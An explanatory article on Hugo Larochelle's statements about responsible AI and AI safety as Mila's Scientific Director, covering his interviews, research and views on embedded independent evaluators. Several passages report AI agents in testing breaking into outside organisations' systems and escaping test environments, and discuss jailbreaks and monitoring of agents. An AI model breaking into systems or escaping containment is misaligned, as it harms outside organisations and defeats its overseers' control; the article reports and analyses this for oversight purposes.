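# Hugo Larochelle on Responsible AI and AI Safety at Mila

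## Larochelle's appointment at Mila and his first statements, September 2025

Hugo Larochelle is a Canadian computer scientist who works on deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. On 2 September 2025 he became Scientific Director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila and held the post until March of that year, is among the best-known scientists to warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Larochelle's views on the dangers of AI are much less well known. He has discussed them publicly only a few times, mostly with journalists, who paraphrased much of what he said. He still held the post in December 2026, when the magazine *L'actualité* named him one of 50 Quebecers to watch, according to UdeMnouvelles' *Douze personnalités liées à l’UdeM parmi les «50 Québécois à suivre»* (2026).

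Mila began in 1993 and is now a non-profit run jointly by several Quebec universities, including the Université de Montréal and McGill. The federal government partly funds it through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which also supports the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Mila also works with companies and has a research partnership with Cohere, a Canadian firm that builds language models for businesses. These details come from *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit that includes Larochelle's first interview in the job. In its press release on his appointment, Mila (2025) counted more than 1,500 researchers and called itself the world's largest academic centre for deep learning.

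As Scientific Director, Larochelle chairs Mila's Scientific Council and sets the strategic direction of its research. Valérie Pisano is Mila's president and chief executive, and the institute also has a board of directors. Larochelle does not run the institute, so his opinions bear more directly on which research it encourages than on its budget or its dealings with government.

### Some terms

*Responsible AI* is work on making and using AI in ways that are fair, accountable and good for society, including work on present harms such as bias and disinformation. *AI safety research* tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. *Capabilities research* makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. A project can fit more than one of these categories. For example, a better method for removing knowledge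 from a trained model could be used to protect someone's privacy and also to remove information about how to make a weapon.

*Catastrophic risk* is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to loss of human control or human extinction. Much of the recent worry concerns *AI agents*, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions themselves, for example on the internet. Unlike a chatbot that gives bad advice, an agent can cause harm without a person acting on what it says.

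The distinction between responsible AI and AI safety matters when interpreting Larochelle's statements, because a scientist can take responsible AI seriously without discussing catastrophe. Mila tends to use the broader term, responsible AI. It lists six strategic research priorities on the website that carries its *Rapport d'impact 2025-2026*: health, responsible AI, environment and energy, AI for science, language and images, and robotics. Safety is not listed separately, though some safety research would fit under responsible AI.

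### From Bengio's student to Google

Larochelle earned his doctorate at the Université de Montréal under Bengio, then was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize. Bengio and Hinton are often called "godfathers" of AI.

Larochelle's early research was on how neural networks learn from unlabelled data. His profile on Mila's website, *Hugo Larochelle*, highlights three lines of work, including denoising autoencoders. Researchers train these networks to restore an input that has been damaged, for example by blanking out part of an image. To do this well, the network must pick up regularities in the data, so it learns useful features without needing labels.

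He also helped popularise neural autoregressive models, which now underlie most generative AI. These break a complicated object into a sequence and predict each element from the ones before it. In symbols, the model writes the probability of a whole sequence as a product,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

and a neural network estimates each factor. A language model that writes one word after another works this way. The remaining line of work, zero-data learning, was an early form of what researchers now call zero-shot learning, in which a model handles a category or task for which it saw no examples in training.

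All of this is capabilities research, and much of what followed seems to have been too. Larochelle co-founded Whetlab, a machine learning startup that Twitter bought in 2015, and worked in Twitter's machine learning group, Cortex. In November 2016 he opened the Montreal office of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research units, and he continued to lead the team after Google merged Brain into Google DeepMind. But the team's later projects included environmental applications, such as estimating the output of rooftop solar panels and detecting wild birds from their chirps, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *Mila picks former Google Brain Montreal head as new scientific director*, an article for the business news site The Logic.

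Larochelle has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post under the federal strategy, since 2018, according to CIFAR's *Hugo Larochelle*. CIFAR also records that he sat on the boards of the machine learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS and co-founded the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

### The succession

Bengio gave up the scientific directorship of Mila on 28 March 2025 for a new position as Founder and Scientific Advisor. In announcing the move that day, Mila (2025) said it would free time for his research on AI safety and his work on international AI governance. Bengio said that the safety work was hard to combine with the director's administrative duties. He kept his seat on Mila's Scientific Council, which Larochelle now chairs, and continued to supervise dozens of students. In June he launched LawZero, a nonprofit for AI safety research.

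Laurent Charlin, an associate professor at HEC Montréal, became interim director on the same day. BetaKit dates his term from May, but HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila interim scientific director* matches Mila's account, and the Canadian Press also places Bengio's move in March. A seven-member committee then searched for a permanent director. Mila had planned to consider its own faculty first and recruit from outside only if necessary.

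Hemmadi accurately points out that Larochelle's two mentors now concentrate on severe risks from AI, while his own team at Google had turned to environmental uses. This contrast between the outgoing and incoming directors does not show that Mila chose Larochelle to move away from safety. Bengio welcomed the appointment, praising his former student's "rigour, creativity and vision". But neither Bengio nor Pisano mentioned AI safety as a reason for choosing him. Pisano came closest when she said that his vision would help guide Mila "with ambition and responsibility".

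### The press release

Larochelle's statement in the press release is four sentences long. He says he takes up the job "with deep enthusiasm and a sense of duty", and he praises Mila's talent and its standing abroad. In the sentence that bears on responsible AI, he says that as the field changes at an unprecedented pace, Mila's work "paves the way for major scientific breakthroughs while making a positive contribution to society". He ends by saying he looks forward to working with Mila's researchers.

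Taken literally, this describes what Mila's work already does. Larochelle does not commit to judging research by its effect on society, or to turning down projects on that basis. The word "while" also presents the two aims as if they never conflict. Often they don't. A better way to identify birds from recordings, for example, advances science and helps conservation. But the aims can conflict when the breakthrough itself is dangerous, such as a method that makes AI agents much better at breaking into computers. Larochelle does not say here what he would do in such a case.

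None of this is surprising in a press release. Communications staff often draft or polish such quotations, and a new director has little reason to begin by listing worries. One can reasonably conclude that Larochelle was content to have social benefit named as an aim of Mila's research. I would not read much more into the sentence if other people had not repeated it the way they have.

*Quebec AI institute Mila names Hugo Larochelle as scientific director* (Deschamps, 2025), the Canadian Press report of the same day, said that he would steer Mila towards breakthroughs "while ensuring its work contributes positively to society". This presents a remark about what Mila does as a commitment by its director. World Press Freedom Canada, which was organising a November symposium on press freedom where he was due to speak, went further. Its *Quebec’s Mila intelligence institute marries AI research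 and the public good* quoted his "sense of duty" and added, in its own words, that at Mila this duty includes safety measures against the short- and long-term risks of AI. Mila may well see its duty that way, but in the press release Larochelle was talking about his duty as Scientific Director, and he mentioned neither safety measures nor long-term risks.

### The BetaKit interview

BetaKit covers startups and technology companies, and the interview reflects its readers' interests. Larochelle said his priorities were to maintain Mila's "high calibre of research", help professors and students commercialise their work, and support new startups. He thought Mila could do more and told the reporter that "we need to be ambitious".

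The commitment to commercialisation is the most concrete of these, since anyone can later count the startups. It also fitted Mila's own institutional plans. Mila's managing director for AI ventures, Stephane Marceau, spoke of its researchers' "strong desire to launch transformative, mission-driven AI ventures". The commitment to research quality is vaguer. It sets a standard but doesn't specify a topic, so excellent work on AI safety would meet it as well as excellent work on faster training.

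Safety is not among the priorities that BetaKit reported. It is hard to know how much this omission matters, because the reporter chose a few lines from a longer conversation. Larochelle may have talked about safety at length, or nobody may have asked. Still, a director who wanted to make safety the theme of his first weeks would probably have got it into the article, so the omission is weak evidence that Larochelle did not want to.

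The closest Larochelle came to assessing the danger of AI was saying that he is "vigilant" about some aspects of it. BetaKit quotes only that one word, paraphrases the rest, and does not specify the aspects, which could include bias, disinformation, job losses or the behaviour of AI agents. The remark directly follows a paragraph on LawZero and Bengio's view that autonomous agents pose "catastrophic" risks if companies develop them irresponsibly, so readers will naturally take it as a reply to Bengio. It may have been one, but BetaKit chose the order of the paragraphs, and Larochelle could be vigilant whether he thinks the danger is low or high.

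In the same sentence the reporter wrote, again not in Larochelle's own words, that he believes businesses can now adopt the technology widely. This is a stronger claim and, on its face, an optimistic one. It implies that the risks of the AI systems of September 2025 were manageable in ordinary commercial use, but it implies nothing about more capable systems. Someone could consistently think that a company should use today's language models to sort its invoices and that the models of a few years later might be extremely dangerous. Larochelle attached no conditions to adoption, such as waiting for outside testing or using more caution with agents that act on their own than with software that drafts text.

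Larochelle expressed the same optimism when he told BetaKit, "I view AI as a key for bringing more intelligence into our economy." He expected Mila to play a large part in "nurturing that technology the right way", which implies that there is also a wrong way, but he did not describe it.

At Google, Larochelle had managed researchers who followed their own lines of inquiry, and he expected to work similarly at Mila: "I'm there to nudge [researchers] in interesting directions." By this account, he would influence professors through encouragement, and would neither order them to do safety research nor keep them from it. The direction he mentioned for his own research was using satellites to monitor biodiversity.

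### Outside posts and recent research

Larochelle also works with startups himself. By late 2026 his Mila profile listed him as Scientific Lead at Adaption Labs and as an adviser to two other startups, Tiptree Systems and Prizmal. Tiptree's own documentation also lists him as an adviser, while the information about the other two roles comes from Mila's profile.

Two former Cohere executives, Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy, founded Adaption to build efficient AI that can "adapt and continuously learn" (BetaKit, *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*). In *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, Kahn (2026) reports the funding and describes the company as a bet on smaller, smarter models. This is capabilities research in that it aims to get more from less computing power. Tiptree offers AI researchers free use of Althea, an agent that reads the literature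 and runs code to check claims. Althea draws on Lacuna, a map of more than 730,000 machine learning papers, and Larochelle's profile includes two papers on Lacuna. He was evidently thinking about such tools early in his directorship, since the Montreal clinical research institute IRCM advertised a talk by him for 11 September 2025 titled "Can AI replace scientists?"

Larochelle's co-authored papers include work on safety, which his September statements would not lead one to expect. Such papers are weak evidence of what a director wants a whole institute to do. One paper deals with toxic output from language models. The usual remedies train a model to make harmful text less likely, but traces of the harmful content remain in its internal representations, and an attacker can bring the behaviour back with a little further training. Larochelle and his co-authors instead trained the model to move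 its internal representations of toxic continuations towards those of harmless ones. They report that the result withstood retraining attacks and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) that defeated earlier methods.

*BRIDGE*, another paper on the list, measures AI capabilities using a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the solver's ability and the task's difficulty. The researchers estimated both from AI models' results on several benchmarks and found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task. This let them use AI results alone to estimate how long a new task would take a person. They forecast that the length of tasks leading models complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every six months, in line with earlier results from METR, a nonprofit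 that evaluates AI systems.

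## What he said university AI research is for, November 2025

Larochelle made his case for university research in an interview that The Logic published on 14 November 2025, ten weeks after he started at Mila. He told the reporter, Murad Hemmadi, that Mila wanted to be "a leader in how we think about the development of AI". *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't* (Hemmadi, 2025) quotes him at more length than BetaKit had, but paraphrases much of his argument.

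Hemmadi writes, without attributing the point to Larochelle, that many industrial labs concentrate on scaling up models built on the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, and on turning them into products. Larochelle said university researchers can help fill gaps that get less attention from industry. His two technical examples were training methods that use much less energy and systems that can learn continually. He said there are "core, scientific foundational ingredients that we still don't have", and that academia "still has a role to play" in finding them. He added that universities and non-profits can apply AI in areas such as health care and the environment, which may not soon become big business.

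Most current models learn during an expensive training run, after which their developers stop changing the models' internal settings, or weights. A system that learned continually would keep gaining knowledge and skills while people used it. Continual learning and cheaper training are capabilities research, whereas the health and environmental uses are meant to benefit society directly. Companies may neglect a medical application because it is unprofitable, so a university that works on it does good that would otherwise go undone. University research on continual learning advances the field, but whether that is good depends on what people do with the resulting systems.

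Both technical topics have drawbacks for safety, which Larochelle does not raise in the interview. Cheaper training saves electricity and lets universities build models they couldn't otherwise afford, but it also makes powerful models available to more people who might misuse them. Continual learning makes testing harder because evaluators usually examine a model before release, and their results are less useful if the model keeps changing afterwards.

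It is also doubtful that industry still neglects these two topics. Adaption Labs, where Larochelle is now Scientific Lead, works on both, though Mila's profile gives no starting date for his role and he may not have had it when he spoke to Hemmadi. In February 2026 Kahn listed two more startups whose work could lead to continual learning. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of them, Ineffable Intelligence, later raised $1.1 billion. Larochelle claimed only that these topics got less attention, and the founders of such startups are betting that the big labs have left something out. But the case for doing this research at universities is weaker when investors will fund it elsewhere.

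AI safety research would fit his argument better. A university has no product to protect, so it has less reason than a company to keep quiet about faults in AI products. Hemmadi does not report Larochelle naming safety as one of the gaps. Larochelle may not have considered it neglected, since the leading AI companies employ their own safety researchers.

### "AI and x"

Larochelle told Hemmadi that he was encouraging more professors and students to do what he calls "AI and x", where x is another field, such as ecology, chemistry or medicine. He thinks new ideas come from bringing together people with different expertise, and Mila is large enough to have many such people. He also thinks the work has become more practical. When he was a student in the early 2000s, he and his peers had to build their models from scratch. "Now, AI is much easier to use," he said, and a researcher can often get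 far by collecting specialised data on trees or proteins and feeding it into an existing system.

Amii and the University of Alberta have also taken this approach, creating 20 faculty positions for people who apply AI to fields like health and energy. Larochelle has some power to promote it at Mila because the Scientific Director decides who can be affiliated with the institute. This gives him more influence than the nudging he had described to BetaKit, and he could use it to bring in safety researchers as well as ecologists.

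His publications and donations suggest that he means what he says about "AI and x". The publications on his Mila profile include a method for splitting birdsong into syllables without human labels and a study of tracing nerve fibres in brain scans. He and his wife, Angèle St-Pierre, have given money to two Quebec universities, particularly for work on AI and environmental sustainability.

### The forest project

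Larochelle discussed an example with Hemmadi, a project with Mélisande Teng, a PhD student, and Etienne Laliberté, an ecologist at the Université de Montréal. They train vision models to count the trees in a forest and identify their species from drone images. One use would be to check forests that companies plant to store carbon, a field where Hemmadi notes concerns about fraud. Larochelle said that tracking what happens on the ground could make such projects more credible and attract more money to them.

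The group described its method in June 2025, before Larochelle joined Mila's leadership. Bengio is also an author, so the outgoing director evidently saw no conflict between this kind of work and his warnings about AI. Teng, Ouaknine and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing SAM to new heights*, started from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large model that Meta released for outlining objects in images. They tested it on three sets of trees that people had already outlined and labelled by hand:

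- tree plantations in Quebec, with nine classes of tree. These sites vary a good deal in size and mix. The largest one listed in *Assessing SAM for Tree Crown Instance Segmentation from Drone Imagery* (2025), an earlier paper from the project, has 5,513 trees, mostly jack pine and white spruce.
- a temperate forest in Quebec, with 22,933 labelled crowns in 18 classes.
- 50 hectares of tropical forest on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, with 2,280 crowns from 112 species, which the researchers grouped mostly by family into 31 classes.

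Their method, BalSAM, adds information about height. Software stitches the overlapping drone photos into one large image and uses the same photos to calculate a map of surface elevation. BalSAM cuts the image into tiles, and SAM's image encoder turns each tile into a set of numerical features. A small network does the same for the elevation map, and BalSAM adds the two sets together. Another trained component then predicts where each crown is and what kind of tree it belongs to, and SAM draws the outline. SAM's encoder has 632 million parameters and stays fixed, so the group could train the rest on a single graphics processor.

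Researchers score a predicted outline A against the hand-drawn outline B by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. A prediction counts as correct if this ratio is high enough and the class is right. Mean average precision combines how many of the real trees a model finds with how many of its predictions are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score is not the percentage of trees identified. The table gives the version that weights each class by how common it is. It compares BalSAM with Mask R-CNN, an older, widely used detector, and with RSPrompter, the SAM-based method BalSAM builds on.

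| Forest | Mask R-CNN | Mask R-CNN with height | RSPrompter | BalSAM (with height) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec plantations | 58.3 | 60.3 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| Temperate forest | 27.3 | 26.8 | 29.4 | 29.1 |
| Tropical forest | 10.3 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 10.4 |

BalSAM did best on the plantations, where the trees are young, well separated and easy to pick out by height. Its lead over RSPrompter there is modest for an average of only three training runs, and it disappears in the other two forests. SAM without adaptation did very badly, scoring about 10 on the plantations even when it only had to find trees and not name them. This qualifies Larochelle's remark about feeding data into an existing system, because the researchers had to adapt the system considerably before it was useful.

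The main difficulty in the tropical forest was classifying the trees. BalSAM scored about 34 in both the temperate and the tropical forest when it only had to find crowns, but when it also had to classify them, its score fell to 29 in the temperate forest and 10 in the tropical one. Even on the plantations, it tended to mistake black spruce for white spruce. Field surveyors tell the two apart by their cones. Teng and colleagues concede that mapping carbon tree by tree might not be possible in tropical forests, and suggest starting with the largest trees, which hold most of the carbon.

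More data may help. *SelvaMask* (Duguay, Baudchon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Laliberté but not Larochelle, provides outlines of 8,861 tree crowns at sites in Panama, Brazil and Ecuador. More than half of the crowns cover less than nine square metres, a size that earlier tropical datasets mostly left out. When two more annotators retraced about 500 crowns, they agreed less on smaller trees, so some of these trees may have no reliable outline for a model to learn.

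The method therefore suits the use Larochelle had in mind fairly well, at least in boreal plantations. It could show that a company planted only half the trees it reported. To estimate carbon, foresters must also combine species, height and crown area using known formulas, a step Teng and colleagues did not test. A drone also cannot show whether the trees would have grown there anyway, a common dispute over carbon credits.

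Laliberté has since used Mila's entrepreneurship programme to found Rubisco AI, which aims to sell the monitoring technology. So this "AI and x" project also served the commercialisation Larochelle had promised in September, and it may soon enter the market.

### Leaving Google and the case for open science

Larochelle joined Mila after nearly nine years at Google. He told Hemmadi that over that time the company became more reluctant to publish its research and to collaborate with universities, which he found understandable given the commercial competition. Hemmadi reports that this "misalignment" with Larochelle's interest in open scientific exchange was part of why he left.

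Others describe the same change at Google. Nolan cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. One former engineer told Nolan that "anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products. Larochelle had joined in 2016. Staff gave other reasons for the many departures, including low morale and better-paid offers elsewhere, but pay does not easily explain Larochelle's move to a university institute.

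Far more researchers move from universities to industry than the reverse. The essay *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, warns that this loss threatens the independent criticism and ethical scrutiny that universities provide. Larochelle was less worried. He said industrial labs had also brought talent to Montreal or kept it there, and that some of those people later join local firms, found startups or teach. But the two people he named, Joelle Pineau and Marc Bellemare, each left a large technology company for a smaller Canadian company, which helps the Canadian economy but does not give universities more independent critics.

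The best safety argument for open science is that outsiders can check published work. According to the *Financial Times*, DeepMind's new rules particularly affected studies that might expose weaknesses in its products, and these are the studies that users and regulators most need. Hemmadi (2024) argues in *Publish or profit* that policymakers will find it harder to monitor and regulate AI if companies keep more of their work secret.

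Publication also spreads capabilities. Google's researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the models behind ChatGPT. Geoffrey Hinton, Larochelle's former supervisor, is among those who want to ban the open release of the most powerful models to keep them from malicious users.

These positions are partly compatible. Hinton objects to releasing models, while Larochelle's complaint was about papers and collaboration. A company could publish a study of how its model fails and keep the model private. The positions are harder to reconcile when a paper is itself dangerous, such as a detailed recipe for training a much more capable agent or a new way to get around a model's safeguards. Larochelle did not say in the interview whether he would want researchers to publish such papers. He treated secrecy as a commercial matter and did not mention that safety is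 sometimes a good reason for it.

He has acknowledged the problem once, in a small way, as a co-author of the forest paper. Near the end, Teng and colleagues advise care in releasing models that can identify the species illegal loggers look for. They still released their code, which seems reasonable because the risk is small. That decision is weak evidence of what he would do with a discovery that could cause a catastrophe.

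### The press freedom keynote

Eight days before the interview appeared, Larochelle spoke at World Press Freedom Canada's symposium on AI and journalism on Parliament Hill in Ottawa. The organisers had prepared the audience for a broader talk than he seems to have given. In their preview, they discussed deepfakes and disinformation and quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on a 25 per cent chance that things "go really, really badly", but none of this came from Larochelle. According to the programme, World Press Freedom Canada's *AI & the Press* (2025), he had 15 minutes to speak and 20 for questions.

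World Press Freedom Canada (2025) published an account of the speech on 27 November. Larochelle told the journalists that AI could give newsrooms "an infinite amount of interns", whose work they would have to supervise and check. He said AI still invents facts and struggles to judge which online sources are reliable. World Press Freedom Canada also paraphrased him as saying that AI cannot detect irony, and he mentioned a system that had mistaken a satirical article from *The Onion* for real news. One such mistake does not show that AI is generally unable to detect irony. World Press Freedom Canada concludes that AI will assist journalists more than replace them because it needs close supervision, but this reasoning holds only while AI remains that unreliable.

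He also described two threats to the press, one of which was a "zero-click future" in which people read an AI summary on a search page and never visit the news site that paid for the reporting. He said that investigating is expensive while summarising is "somewhat a simpler task", so it was "a legitimate concern" if all the money went to the summaries. The account uses Google's summaries as its example but does not make clear whether Larochelle himself criticised Google, his former employer.

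The other threat was the "liar's dividend," in which a politician can dismiss a genuine video as fake because people know that AI can fake one. Both are the kind of present harm that responsible AI deals with. The account includes nothing from him about AI agents or loss of control, which he had little reason to bring up with an audience of journalists and so little time.

He proposed broad AI literacy as the remedy, which he also supported in The Logic. It would have to include how to check whether a recording is genuine, because people who learn only that any video might be fake are easier for such a politician to fool.

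## What he said about AI incidents and independent evaluators, September 2026

In summer 2026, when Larochelle had been in the job for nearly a year, AI agents that companies were testing broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had hacked it inadvertently in July, and that OpenAI conceded in late August that it could have reacted sooner. The breaches prompted some technology and government leaders to call again for curbs on AI.

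Shortly before midnight on 15 September, about ten people smashed windows at Mila's building in Montreal and covered the walls with graffiti. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby, according to *Intelligence artificielle*, a Canadian Press story in L'Écho de Laval the next morning. The story mentions no motive. A few hours later ALL IN opened, a large Canadian AI conference that Mila helps to organise.

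At the conference, Larochelle gave an interview to Mon Carnet, Bruno Guglielminetti's French-language technology podcast, which released it on 21 September. According to Guglielminetti's summary, Larochelle saw the possible arrival of independent evaluators inside the large AI labs as an important step towards new norms of oversight and transparency. He saw the next step as building ways to monitor autonomous agents and assess the organisations that make them, in order to earn the trust that adoption needs. The wording is Guglielminetti's, so a phrase like "important step" may not be Larochelle's own.

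Even so, his remarks were much more specific than a year earlier, when BetaKit quoted him only as "vigilant" about some aspects of AI. This time he supported a particular safeguard and named the kind of system that worried him.

### What an evaluator inside a lab can do

AI companies test their own models before release, and some let outsiders test them too. An outside tester might give an agent a practice network to attack and measure how far it gets, or use prompts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A tester who receives only the finished model can learn a lot about what it can do, but can't tell whether the company left out an inconvenient result or ignored a warning from its own staff. An evaluator who works inside the company could read internal records, question employees and examine unreleased models.

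OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to the Hugging Face incident. No test of the model would have uncovered this, because it concerns how OpenAI handled the incident. The public knows about it because OpenAI chose to publish it. Evaluators might not have prevented the breach, since the agents were already being tested when they broke out. An evaluator therefore also has to check how well the company contains an agent during testing.

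The idea was in the news when Larochelle spoke. Anthropic had promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Two days later, Ough (2026) observed in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the heads of rival companies rarely support one another in public. Larochelle was therefore welcoming access the companies had already offered.

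On 18 September, the day after ALL IN closed, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations published an open letter on how the companies should go about it. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported on Canadian support for the letter in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*. The interview cannot have been a reply to the letter, whether or not Larochelle signed it.

The signatories want every company that builds the most advanced models to admit evaluators. These would examine the models, any serious incidents, and the company's training, deployment and safeguards. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) includes these conditions:

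- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds.
- Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings and the access they had.

The last condition matters because a report that finds no evidence of a problem means little if the evaluator never saw the records where the evidence would have been. Readers can only tell whether this happened if they know what the company showed the evaluator.

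### How the arrangement can fail

Two companies have since put the idea into practice. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of the evaluation nonprofit METR now had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

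OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each evaluator works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and is glad OpenAI did this without being forced to. He also points out that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz suspects OpenAI is retreating from the pledge, though he hopes the first phase will lead to something stronger.

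A fixed scope is a problem when nobody knows beforehand where the danger is. An evaluator whose agreement covers only a model's ability to hack may have no right to ask why staff were slow to respond to an alarm. The METR staff at Anthropic are better placed to follow up on something unexpected.

Some redaction is reasonable. A report on how an agent escaped its test environment could help someone else's agent do the same, and companies have legitimate trade secrets. But companies also have an interest in hiding what embarrasses them, and an outsider can't tell why a company blacked out a paragraph. The open letter calls for evaluators to keep "full editorial control", which is hard to reconcile with a company's right to redact. It would help if evaluators could at least say that a redaction had removed something important to their conclusions.

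Delays are less noticeable than redactions but can do as much damage. Companies replace their models every few months, so a warning published six months late may describe a model that few people still use.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the concern that even a well-placed evaluator may not produce anything useful, and discusses how to get useful results from the access companies have promised. Six people can't read everything a large company writes down, and full access will do them little good if they don't know which records to ask for.

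Larochelle is reported as speaking of norms, which are weaker than laws. A company can stop following a norm when it becomes expensive, and OpenAI's first agreements were already narrower than its chief executive had promised two months earlier. This is a reason not to rely on norms alone, but it doesn't undermine Larochelle's remark, since he described evaluators as a step, and legislators can learn from a voluntary practice what to require later. In Guglielminetti's summary, Larochelle does not call for legislation.

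### Monitoring agents and earning trust

The second half of Larochelle's reported view combines two tasks. To monitor an agent, a company has to record what it does, notice when it goes beyond its instructions, and stop it in time. This is harder than checking a chatbot's answers, because each action may look harmless even when the sequence is harmful. Opening a file, copying a password from it and logging in to another machine could be part of routine maintenance or a break-in.

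The other task is to assess the organisation. A good monitor does little good if nobody reads its alerts, or if a manager can switch it off to meet a deadline. Larochelle was right to want both, and the signatories of the open letter also ask evaluators to look at companies' practices and models.

He reportedly said the purpose of all this was to earn trust so that people will adopt AI. In this view, adoption depends on trust, which depends on oversight. He had not mentioned either condition when he spoke to BetaKit about business adoption in September 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind, since the later remark was about autonomous agents.

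Trust is an odd aim, however, because a company can gain it by choosing a friendly evaluator and lose it by publishing an honest account of its failures. An evaluator who finds a serious problem has done exactly what safety requires, but the finding is a setback if the purpose of evaluation is adoption. A better aim would be for people to trust AI systems only as far as the systems deserve it. Larochelle may well have meant this, but he is not reported as saying what a company should do when an evaluation goes badly, for example whether it should hold back the model.

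### His priorities over a year

Guglielminetti also lists Mila's priorities as they came up in the interview: AI safety, multi-agent systems, continual learning, AI for scientific discovery, robotics and information integrity. He adds work with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, on open tools for AI agents. The table compares this list with what BetaKit and The Logic reported in 2025. A dash means the journalist did not report the subject as a priority.

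| Subject | September 2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | – | – | Yes |
| Startups and commercialisation | Yes | – | – |
| Continual learning | – | Yes | Yes |
| Training with less energy | – | Yes | – |
| AI for other fields | Biodiversity, in his own research | "AI and x" | Scientific discovery |
| Multi-agent systems | – | – | Yes |
| Robotics | – | – | Yes |
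| Information integrity | – | – | Yes |

The most striking change is the appearance of AI safety. The three conversations were too different to show that the summer's incidents changed Larochelle's mind. The two in 2025 were largely about startups and university research, while Mon Carnet spoke to him when evaluators were in the news. The last list also gives Mila's priorities, which may not be in the order Larochelle himself would choose.

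Some of the other changes are smaller than they look. Information integrity covers the deepfakes and disinformation he had already discussed with journalists in Ottawa, and scientific discovery is close to "AI and x". Mila was also still interested in startups, since in autumn 2026 it was recruiting founders for a four-month programme.

The list also leaves open how to balance safety and capabilities. Continual learning and robotics are mostly capabilities research. Research on multi-agent systems, in which several agents work together or compete, could serve either, because researchers can study how to make a team of agents more productive or how such a team goes wrong. Someone who lists all of these alongside safety evidently thinks an institute can pursue them together. That is plausible for an institute of Mila's size, but it doesn't settle which should take priority when they conflict,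 as continual learning and testing before release do.

### Mila's own safety work

Mila was working on safety before the interview, and its idea of responsible AI includes safety. The programme's web page, *Responsible AI*, mentions bias, privacy and language models that confidently state false things, as well as research on "aligning and controlling AI systems". The page lists a paper by well-known researchers that warns of an irreversible loss of human control.

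The most visible project is the AI Safety Studio, which Mila launched on 10 October 2025 with public money for AI safety (Mila, 2025). Larochelle had been director for barely six weeks, so others had probably planned most of it. The studio's three priorities are guardrails (separate controls that block harmful exchanges with a chatbot), tests that follow a model over many turns of a conversation or task, and research on aligning language models with human values. The tests are meant to cover agents as well as chatbots, which makes them similar to the monitoring that Larochelle spoke about a year later.

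The Studio began with suicide prevention among young people. In June 2026 Mila announced a partnership with ROOST, a nonprofit that makes open-source safety tools (Mila, 2026). In July the two released an early version of the first guardrail, a model that developers can add to a chatbot to flag responses that encourage suicide or handle a young person's distress badly. For now it reviews responses one at a time, according to the July announcement (Mila, 2026). This is a limitation because an encouraging reply that is harmless in most conversations can be dangerous if the user has just talked about suicide. Mila plans further tools that take longer conversations into account.

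Mila also wants to limit chatbot responses that feed users' delusions and has called mental health safeguards a top research priority, according to BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*. So far, then, the Studio has mostly tried to protect people from what chatbots tell them. A filter on chatbot responses won't stop an agent from breaking into a company's computers.

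None of this can simply be credited to Larochelle. The announcements of the Studio and the ROOST partnership quote Pisano and Simona Gandrabur, who leads the Studio, but not him. He signed the foreword to the 2024-2025 impact report with Pisano and the chairman of the board. In Mila's *Leading in a New Era*, the three count the Canadian launch of LawZero and a contribution to the first International AI Safety Report among the year's achievements. For the coming year, they promise broader AI literacy and more ventures based on Mila's research, but nothing on safety. Because three people signed the text, it is better evidence of Mila's priorities in late 2025 than of Larochelle's own.

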